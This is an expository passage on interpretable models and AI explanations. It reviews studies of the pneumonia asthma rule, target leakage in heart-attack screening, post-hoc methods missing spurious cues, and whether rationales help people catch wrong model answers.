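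The reason came from another method in the project, which learned readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without that care.

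The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For instance, if pregnant women had also received extra care, the networks might have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see and change its weight.

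Developers can inspect a readable model to find errors that an opaque model trained on the same data may share, but they can't use it to find patterns that only the opaque model has learned.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with pair terms on data from the project. It had an AUROC of 0.858 on 4,352 test patients, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The original neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model was probably about as good as the network.

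The new model also linked asthma to low risk, and its curves revealed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate exposed an oddity in the records, which listed a rate of 0 for 91% of patients. A 0 meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

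An expert can repair such a model by deleting or changing one term. Suppose a patient's score is −2.2 without the asthma term, and asthma adds −0.3. The total of −2.5 converts to a 7.6% chance of death. Deleting the term raises this to 10%, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 13%. The expert can't estimate the corrected value from the data, because they don't show what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care. Deleting the term may not fully fix the problem if related inputs, such as wheezing, carry some of the same pattern.

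### Why the asthma error could pass an accuracy test

The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set. Suppose that 5 in 100 asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25 in 100 would die if they went home. Both sets record 5 deaths per 100, so a model that predicts 5% does well on the test and one that predicts 25% does badly. The model estimates

P(death | patient's details, usual care)

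but the hospital needs to know

P(death | patient's details, treatment at home)

Caruana (2022) argues in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that whether the model is correct depends on its use. The original model suits an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under usual care, but it needs repair before it guides treatment. More test data from the same hospitals would not reveal the difference.

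London's supporters could fairly object that nobody had tested the model on choosing which patients to send home. A randomised trial of that use might well have exposed the error, but only by sending asthmatic patients home and counting the deaths, whereas inspecting the model exposed it before anyone was at risk.

Inspection worked because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Inspection is less conclusive when the pattern is unfamiliar. In the newer model, the risk of death also jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement, and the second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients or be an artefact of the model. The curve alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

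### Ten models for heart-attack screening

A misleading accuracy figure can also spread through a whole field. Many studies have trained heart disease screening models on a large US telephone survey, typically reporting an AUROC of about 0.89. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab et al., 2026) tested how much of that performance came from inputs that wouldn't help in real screening.

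The researchers used answers from 442,067 people in 2022, of whom 5.7% said a doctor had diagnosed them with a heart attack. The ten models included two kinds of logistic regression, a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which was the transparent model they focused on. The other two were tabular foundation models, which are large networks that developers train in advance on other tables. These models can make predictions for a new table from example rows.

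The researchers then removed inputs in stages. The first two they removed were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, which they thought were likely to follow a heart attack. Using such inputs is called target leakage, because they reveal the outcome being predicted. The table shows AUROC.

| Inputs | Explainable boosting machine | Lowest of the ten | Highest of the ten |
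|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.893 |
| Without the diagnosis and the scan | 0.843 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Also without a past stroke | 0.835 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| Only 15 that people can report themselves | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.823 |

Removing the two inputs lowered every model's AUROC by 0.049 to 0.051, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

The researchers had decided in advance to ignore differences in AUROC smaller than 0.005. By that standard, the transparent model was no worse than any of the nine others at any stage. Without the two inputs, it was statistically equivalent to eight of them and slightly better than the ninth, a foundation model that had seen only samples of the training data. The transparent model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the other foundation model took over 19 minutes.

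The researchers in this study identified the leakage from their knowledge of what the survey questions meant, not from a transparent model. They chose which inputs to remove before they trained any model. Someone without that knowledge might have noticed the leakage in a readable model, where a large contribution from an angina diagnosis would stand out.

What counts as leakage is also partly a matter of judgement. Angina can come before a heart attack. But the survey asks about past heart attacks, so the models identify people who have already had one rather than predict who will have one. Some of the remaining inputs, such as general health and difficulty walking, could also be consequences of a heart attack. The researchers acknowledge that some leakage probably remains, for example in how recently people had a check-up.

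They also applied the 2022 models, unchanged, to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023, and AUROC fell by less than 0.002. This is good evidence that the models are stable from one year to the next. But a model with leaked inputs would probably have passed too if the new survey asked the same questions, so a later sample from the same source is a poor test for leakage.

### Repairing the gap between women and men

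To use the models for screening, the researchers set a threshold to detect about 85% of people who had had a heart attack. At that threshold, the transparent model detected 89.0% of the men in this group but 75.4% of the women. Over five random splits of the data, the gap in detection rates averaged 12.8 percentage points, and it was 12.7 points for XGBoost, an opaque model. The table compares ways to close the gap. The "cleared" columns show the percentage of people without a past heart attack whom the model did not flag.

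| Change | Gap, transparent | Cleared, transparent | Gap, XGBoost | Cleared, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 67.9 | 0.127 | 67.9 |
| Delete all terms that involve sex | 0.043 | 64.8 | not possible | not possible |
| Edit those terms and add an offset for each sex | 0.010 | 66.4 | not possible | not possible |
| Separate thresholds for women and men | 0.013 | 66.3 | 0.011 | 66.4 |
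| Reweight the training data | 0.009 | 66.2 | 0.012 | 66.1 |

Deleting the terms for sex left a third of the gap, because other inputs differ between women and men. Adding an offset for each sex closed most of the rest. But adding a fixed number to every woman's score has the same effect as lowering the threshold for women, which is also possible with an opaque model. This helps explain why separate thresholds worked about as well, including for XGBoost.

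The advantage of the transparent model here is that people can see and review the repair. The model's pair terms show that the effect of sex depends on age, general health and smoking, and each edit is recorded and reversible. However, the repair increased the difference between women and men in the share of flagged people who had really had a heart attack, from 3.8 to 7.0 percentage points. Separate thresholds had the same effect.

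### Testing SHAP and LIME against exact importances

People can read the explainable boosting machine, so the importance of each input is known exactly. The researchers used these importances to check post-hoc methods. They scored each method by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of inputs and 0 when they agree on half the pairs.

SHAP, applied to the transparent model, reached 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, which means it ordered about 94% of pairs correctly with 500 samples. LIME stayed at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it used. The ten inputs it ranked highest included only about six of the true top ten.

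LIME may fall short partly because it measures slopes, which need not match an input's overall contribution. Still, a developer who used LIME to look for leaked inputs could easily miss one. SHAP would be a reasonable first check here, but a developer needs neither method when the model itself is readable.

### Can post-hoc methods reveal unknown false cues?

Developers of image models often have no interpretable model that is equally accurate. LIME exposed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow, so post-hoc methods can sometimes reveal false cues. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether these methods can reveal false cues when the user doesn't know what to look for.

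The researchers planted the cues themselves. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, and they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They called a network faulty if adding the tag to other images switched its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time. A sound network had to switch less than 10% of the time.

They then compared heat maps from four post-hoc methods. The table shows how similar the maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar, and unrelated images score close to 0.

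| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against sound network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps correctly highlighted the tag when the faulty network used it (first row), but they also falsely highlighted it for a network that did not use it (second row). When the cue was a blurred background, every method performed poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

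The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. For three of the methods, however, the two networks' maps had low similarity. The better argument for their conclusion is that the user has only one network and so can't compare maps, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

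They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. When the researchers warned people about possible false cues, only one method brought the rating down to 2. That method measures how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user names, so it can only test for cues that someone has already thought of.

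*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure this and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some post-hoc methods. Later work suggests that unknown cues are easier to find when software looks for patterns across many cases. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the parts of recordings that explained a classifier's decisions, had audio-language models describe them, and used a language model to list recurring themes. A person could then see that one classifier relied on laughter to detect applause. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to regions of the training images and report that this revealed patches that ordinary heat maps missed.

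Delzer and Bender tested a tool called SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps so that an unusual strategy appears as a cluster. It struggled when the cue the model relied on was complex or when very few images lacked it. Once developers knew about a cue, repair methods based on explanations generally worked better than others. The most consistent method adds training images slightly altered to flip the model's decision. But most of the methods need someone to label which images contain the cue. Developers also can't reliably tell which repaired model is best when the validation data has few counterexamples.

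### Finding a cue by changing the input

Developers can also find false cues without looking inside a model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" often appears in contradictions, but this alone doesn't show that a model relies on it. Their method checks in four steps:

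1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that tests whether a text contains the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, both in one part of the data and in another part held back for checking.
3. For each remaining pattern, the method checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when that label is wrong.
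4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the method measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

For example, if removing "never" lowers the average probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.65, the classifier depends on the word. The method confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for the language model BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which had the same training data. A developer who looked only at the data would have missed this difference.

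The repair retrains the last layer on examples balanced between texts with and without each pattern. It raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on HANS, a test made to catch models that rely on such patterns. On a dataset of online comments, the group with the lowest accuracy reached 70.1%, the same as when people had labelled the groups by hand.

This is stronger evidence than a heat map, because it measures what happens when the cue is removed. But the method can only find patterns that a language model proposes and can write as a program, so it works better for patterns in words than for something like a blurred background. When a text contains several suspected patterns, the rewriting normally removes them together, so some of the effect measured for one pattern may come from another.

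### Errors that inspection cannot fix

Some errors remain after developers have removed every bad rule and false cue. After Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed the two leaked inputs, all ten models levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.84. When models as different as logistic regression and a large foundation model reach the same limit, the limit probably comes from the data. Some people in the survey will have misreported a heart attack or never known they had one, and this noise also narrows the gaps between models.

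Out of 1,000 people like those in the survey, about 57 have had a heart attack. At the screening threshold, the transparent model flags 48 of them, along with about 303 people who have not had one, so only about one flag in seven is correct. The model's curves may explain each of those 303 mistakes, but they won't show how to avoid them.

Changing the threshold doesn't add information either. The model's detection rate differed by 0.597 between age groups. Using a separate threshold for each group cut this difference to 0.073, but the share of people without a heart attack whom the model cleared fell from 68.4% to 55.9%.

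The remedy depends on the source of the remaining error. If information is missing, developers need new inputs. After the leaked inputs were gone, the survey data included neither blood pressure nor cholesterol, which doctors use in a standard formula for heart risk. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, hospital records might be more accurate than people's memories. If the remaining error is due to chance, the organisation has to decide whether the current accuracy is good enough for the purpose.

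Comparing several models can help developers recognise such a limit, but similar scores don't show that the data are sound. All ten models had also scored close to 0.89 when they used the leaked inputs.

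## How explanations help or mislead people when the model is often wrong

A doctor, loan officer or student who uses a model usually can't fix it. They see one answer at a time and have to decide whether to accept it. They lose little by accepting every answer if the model is nearly always right, but if it is often wrong, they need a way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Many people hope explanations will provide it.

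### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions made with a model's advice only if it helps the person verify the model's answer. Suppose a model's answer is that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check this. If the explanation shows the path, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

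If a model says there is a way through a maze and draws a path, a person can confirm the answer by checking that the path crosses no walls. If the path does cross a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer may still be right because there may be another way through. The path would also be of little use if the model were asked which of three exits is nearest. If it says the left one, a path to that exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit only if the model drew the shortest path to each of the three exits.

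Most explanations that researchers have tested with people show which inputs the model relied on. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the review concludes that the film was terrible. The highlights may show exactly what caused the error, but someone who reads nothing else will probably agree with the model. By contrast, if the highlighted sentence says that Einstein was born in Ulm, a reader who trusts the source can confirm his birthplace from that sentence alone.

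Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people also did well with just the model's answer and confidence score. The pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already available.

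They also argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision, because people can check a sound argument even if it doesn't describe how the model found the answer.

If people can verify answers, even a very poor model can help a little. Fok and Weld imagine a model that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time unaided. If the explanations let her recognise every correct answer, she accepts those and does the rest herself:

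0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

She gains two percentage points and has to read every explanation to get them. A person who is right 50% of the time would gain five points.

### When visible workings made a mistake harder to notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In most of the experiments, the model used either two or eight inputs.

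People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its output best, so transparency improved simulatability. But they followed the model no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where its predictions were better than their own.

One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't.

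The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the unusual layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, people made no earlier estimates and the difference returned, but a message pointing out the unusual layout removed it again. These results are good evidence for the distraction theory, although the third experiment also changed which earlier guess people could see when they made their final estimate.

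The weights did contain the information people needed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose this apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Researchers who were looking for a flaw found it by reading the model, much as the pneumonia team found the asthma rule, but reading the model didn't help people who were pricing one apartment after another.

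Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found no significant benefit from explanations that gave a short rule behind each prediction. They asked 300 people to predict either someone's income or whether someone would be re-arrested. The income model was right about 84% of the time, and the re-arrest model about 69%. Seeing the income model's predictions made people more accurate, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy further. On re-arrest, neither the predictions nor the explanations made a significant difference. Only 14 of the 200 people who had a model's help were more accurate than the model. These results fit Fok and Weld's thesis, because a rule may show why a model predicted re-arrest but can't show whether the person will be re-arrested.

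### How well rationales expose wrong answers

Written rationales might do better, since they can give reasons for the answer itself. Zhu and colleagues tested this with their error verifiability score, which averages a rater's success rate over four groups of answers. The groups are defined by whether the answer is correct and whether the rater had judged it rightly without a rationale. The group that often matters most in practice is wrong answers that the rater accepts without a rationale.

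The raters were three small language models. Zhu and colleagues let the models reason briefly when they saw only the answer but not when they saw the rationale, because these settings came closest to the judgements of 19 students. The score therefore depends partly on these settings.

The researchers followed two models, Tulu 3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through four stages of training. On school maths problems, Tulu's accuracy rose by 56 percentage points from the first stage to the last, but error verifiability changed little. It peaked after the models were trained to imitate worked examples, then fell after preference training, which teaches a model to write responses that people prefer. For Tulu, the raters' success rate on tempting mistakes dropped from 72% to 60% after preference training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes the rationales for wrong answers more fluent and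 so removes clues to the error.

In a comparison of seven models on five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. OLMo2-7B, one of the weaker models, often had the highest score.

Question difficulty may contribute as well as persuasive writing. An accurate model mostly fails on hard questions, where mistakes are difficult to spot however it presents them. The four groups only partly account for this, because within a group of wrong answers, one model's questions can still be harder than another's. Whatever the cause, a user who switches to a more accurate model will meet fewer errors but may catch a smaller share of them.

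### Adding information to a rationale

Zhu and colleagues tried to raise the score by rewriting rationales without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language did not consistently help, and on school maths each lowered the score for all three models tested. Making only the least confident rationales sound uncertain worked no better than making all of them sound uncertain, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were wrong.

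Two other methods did raise the score, and both added information:

- Reflect-and-rephrase compares a solution with other attempts at the same problem, then rewrites it to mention where they disagree. If one attempt says that 4 × 2 = 6 and the others say 8, the new version casts doubt on that step.
- Oracle-rephrase splits a rationale into separate factual claims and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one. The new version flags any claim that is wrong or that the checker can't verify.

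The table shows the score before and after rewriting. The first two columns use reflect-and-rephrase and the last two use oracle-rephrase.

| Model | Competition maths | School maths | Academic subjects | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.763 → 0.803 | 0.773 → 0.800 | 0.625 → 0.711 | 0.636 → 0.705 |
| Tulu 3.1-8B | 0.778 → 0.802 | 0.757 → 0.805 | 0.657 → 0.723 | 0.685 → 0.723 |
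| OLMo2-7B | 0.734 → 0.795 | 0.736 → 0.819 | 0.640 → 0.685 | 0.670 → 0.696 |

Reflect-and-rephrase did not work reliably on factual questions. On questions about common misconceptions, it lowered Tulu's score by 0.069, perhaps because the model can repeat the same false claim across several attempts.

The gains are modest, and those from oracle-rephrase depend on having a better model available. A user with access to that model might do better to ask it directly. Zhu and colleagues measured the gains only with language models as raters, so the results don't show how much the new versions would help people. Some human evidence does support prover-verifier games.

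### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested rationales on people who could follow them but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the questions came from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

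Each of the five conditions had 25 people. The table gives percentages. The "wrong answers rejected" column can be calculated from the other two because half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All answers judged rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 | 46.7 | 53.8 |
| An argument for it | 75.0 | 41.6 | 58.3 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6 | 47.8 | 56.2 |
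| The model's full reasoning | 76.0 | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 53.1 | 60.4 |

The full reasoning and the two-sided arguments gave the same overall result. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones. People who saw the two-sided arguments improved less on correct answers but more on wrong ones. People were worst at rejecting wrong answers when they saw only an argument in favour of the answer.

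False trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation, at 47.3%. It was between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other conditions, which doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust. They also write that only two-sided arguments improved judgements of both correct and wrong answers, but the summary also slightly improved both. All these differences are uncertain because each condition had only about 200 judgements. For example, the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% is about 13 judgements.

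People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. In 83% of cases, they said that one-sided arguments helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. The figure for the full reasoning was 56.5%. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't.

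A person can also reject a wrong answer out of general suspicion, without finding the mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a design that can distinguish suspicion from finding the mistake. People read reasoning that is correct except for one inserted false premise or wrong calculation, and are asked to locate the error and say what kind it is.

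### When accepting every answer works better

Whether an explanation is worth reading depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a reader accepts a share r of its correct answers and rejects a share s of its wrong ones. The share of answers the reader judges rightly is

rp + s(1 − p)

Someone who accepts everything judges a share p rightly. That is the better policy when

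p > s ÷ (1 − r + s)

With the rates from the exam study, the threshold is about 0.54 for the answer alone, 0.65 with the full reasoning and 0.62 with arguments on both sides. By a similar calculation, rejecting everything is best when p is below about 0.47, 0.42 and 0.41 respectively.

The table shows the percentage of answers judged rightly at three levels of model accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Answer alone | Full reasoning | Arguments on both sides | Accept everything | Reject everything |
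|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51 | 54 | 57 | 30 | 70 |
| 60% | 55 | 64 | 62 | 60 | 40 |
| 90% | 59 | 73 | 66 | 90 | 10 |

Palod and colleagues did not make this calculation and tested only an accuracy of 50%. The calculation assumes that r and s stay fixed, but people who learn that a model is usually right would probably accept more of its answers. It also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm, arguments on both sides look better by comparison.

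For these readers, the full reasoning was worth using only if the model was right roughly 42% to 65% of the time. Below that range, they would have done better to ignore the model, although rejecting an answer doesn't supply the correct one. The range is narrow because these readers were not much better than chance at judging the answers, and it would be wider for people who could check the answers.

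### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

In another study, explanations helped a lot. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The model, ChatGPT-5, was right on six of the ten. The table shows results in percent for the 20 students in each condition.

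| Shown with the model's answer | Students' accuracy | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Model's probabilities for each option | 47.0 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5 | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| Model's explanation | 72.5 | 89.2 | 47.5 |

Only the students who saw the model's explanations scored above 60%, the score they would have got by accepting all of the model's answers. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

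One likely reason for this success is that the prompt asked the model for a sentence or two about every option, not just the one it chose, so a student could compare the case for each. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each explanation against the text.

The result fits poorly with Fok and Weld's classification, though not necessarily with their thesis. The expert explanations came from an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, and Fok and Weld had listed that study's explanations of logic questions among those that don't allow verification. The model's explanations seem to have made the same kind of question easier to check. However, all the students in this study had the model's help, so it doesn't show that they did better than they would have alone.

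Cohen and colleagues found no such gain on visual puzzles, where people choose the missing picture in a pattern. The models' answers were again right 60% of the time. People's accuracy was 24.6% without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and explanations, heat maps and probabilities made no significant difference. People who saw written explanations corrected only 16% of the wrong answers.

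In a smaller study with 27 people, accuracy on these puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

A description in words may be hard to check against a pattern of shapes. But the written explanations for the puzzles also came from a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was prompted only for the logic behind the best choice. The studies can't show which of these differences mattered most.

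### Showing people the source

When an answer comes from a document, people can check it against that document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that a language model had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were false. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

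| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judged rightly (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Accepted as correct (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in how many false answers they caught. The figures imply that people rejected about 74% of the false answers with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanation. People with the explanation did almost as well overall because they accepted nearly every true answer, and most answers were true.

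If the model had been right only 40% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged about 82% of answers correctly with the paragraphs and 64% with the explanation. At 90% accuracy, they would have done better with the explanation, judging 92% of answers correctly compared with 84% with the paragraphs. An organisation that tests explanations only with an accurate model could therefore conclude that they work well and miss how much they mislead people when the model is often wrong.

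This comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, including the false ones, although it sometimes objected instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, so people had good reason to treat the text as an independent check, when most of it was written to defend the answer.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found less harm from explanations when people could also read the evidence. They asked 208 people to judge a model's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which it got wrong. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen. People chose to use the model's wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and 36% with neither. The differences were not significant.

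Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. Easy access probably contributed, since 64% of people in this study opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Explanations replaced some of this reading, since people without one were more likely to open all the documents. Warren and colleagues had no group without the documents, so they can't show how much the documents reduced mistakes.

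Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### What the reader is able to check

The same explanation can help one reader and distract another. In the exam study, people who said they already knew the answer judged 80% of the model's answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 64% when they also saw its full reasoning. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 47% and 59%. These groups were small, but Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their 19 students judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the rationale. For language models that had no chance to reason before judging, the rationale improved accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

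An explanation seems most useful to someone who can follow its steps but couldn't easily have produced them. A reader who can solve the problem has little need for it, and one who can't assess the steps can judge it only by how it is written. If the explanation is a summary, it may also leave out the step that contains the mistake.

The type of answer also matters. In Irons and colleagues' study, all three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as where the research took place. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. Checking a summary requires knowing what it left out, which a short explanation is unlikely to include.

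For some questions, nobody can check the answer when the decision is made. A loan officer can check a model's statement that "debt payments take 55% of income" against the application, but this doesn't establish that the applicant will fall behind. Two identical applicants may have different outcomes. Fok and Weld therefore argue that people should rely on a model when it is more likely than they are to be right, and should not judge that choice by how a single case turns out. The most useful information for the loan officer may be how often the model has been right about similar applicants.
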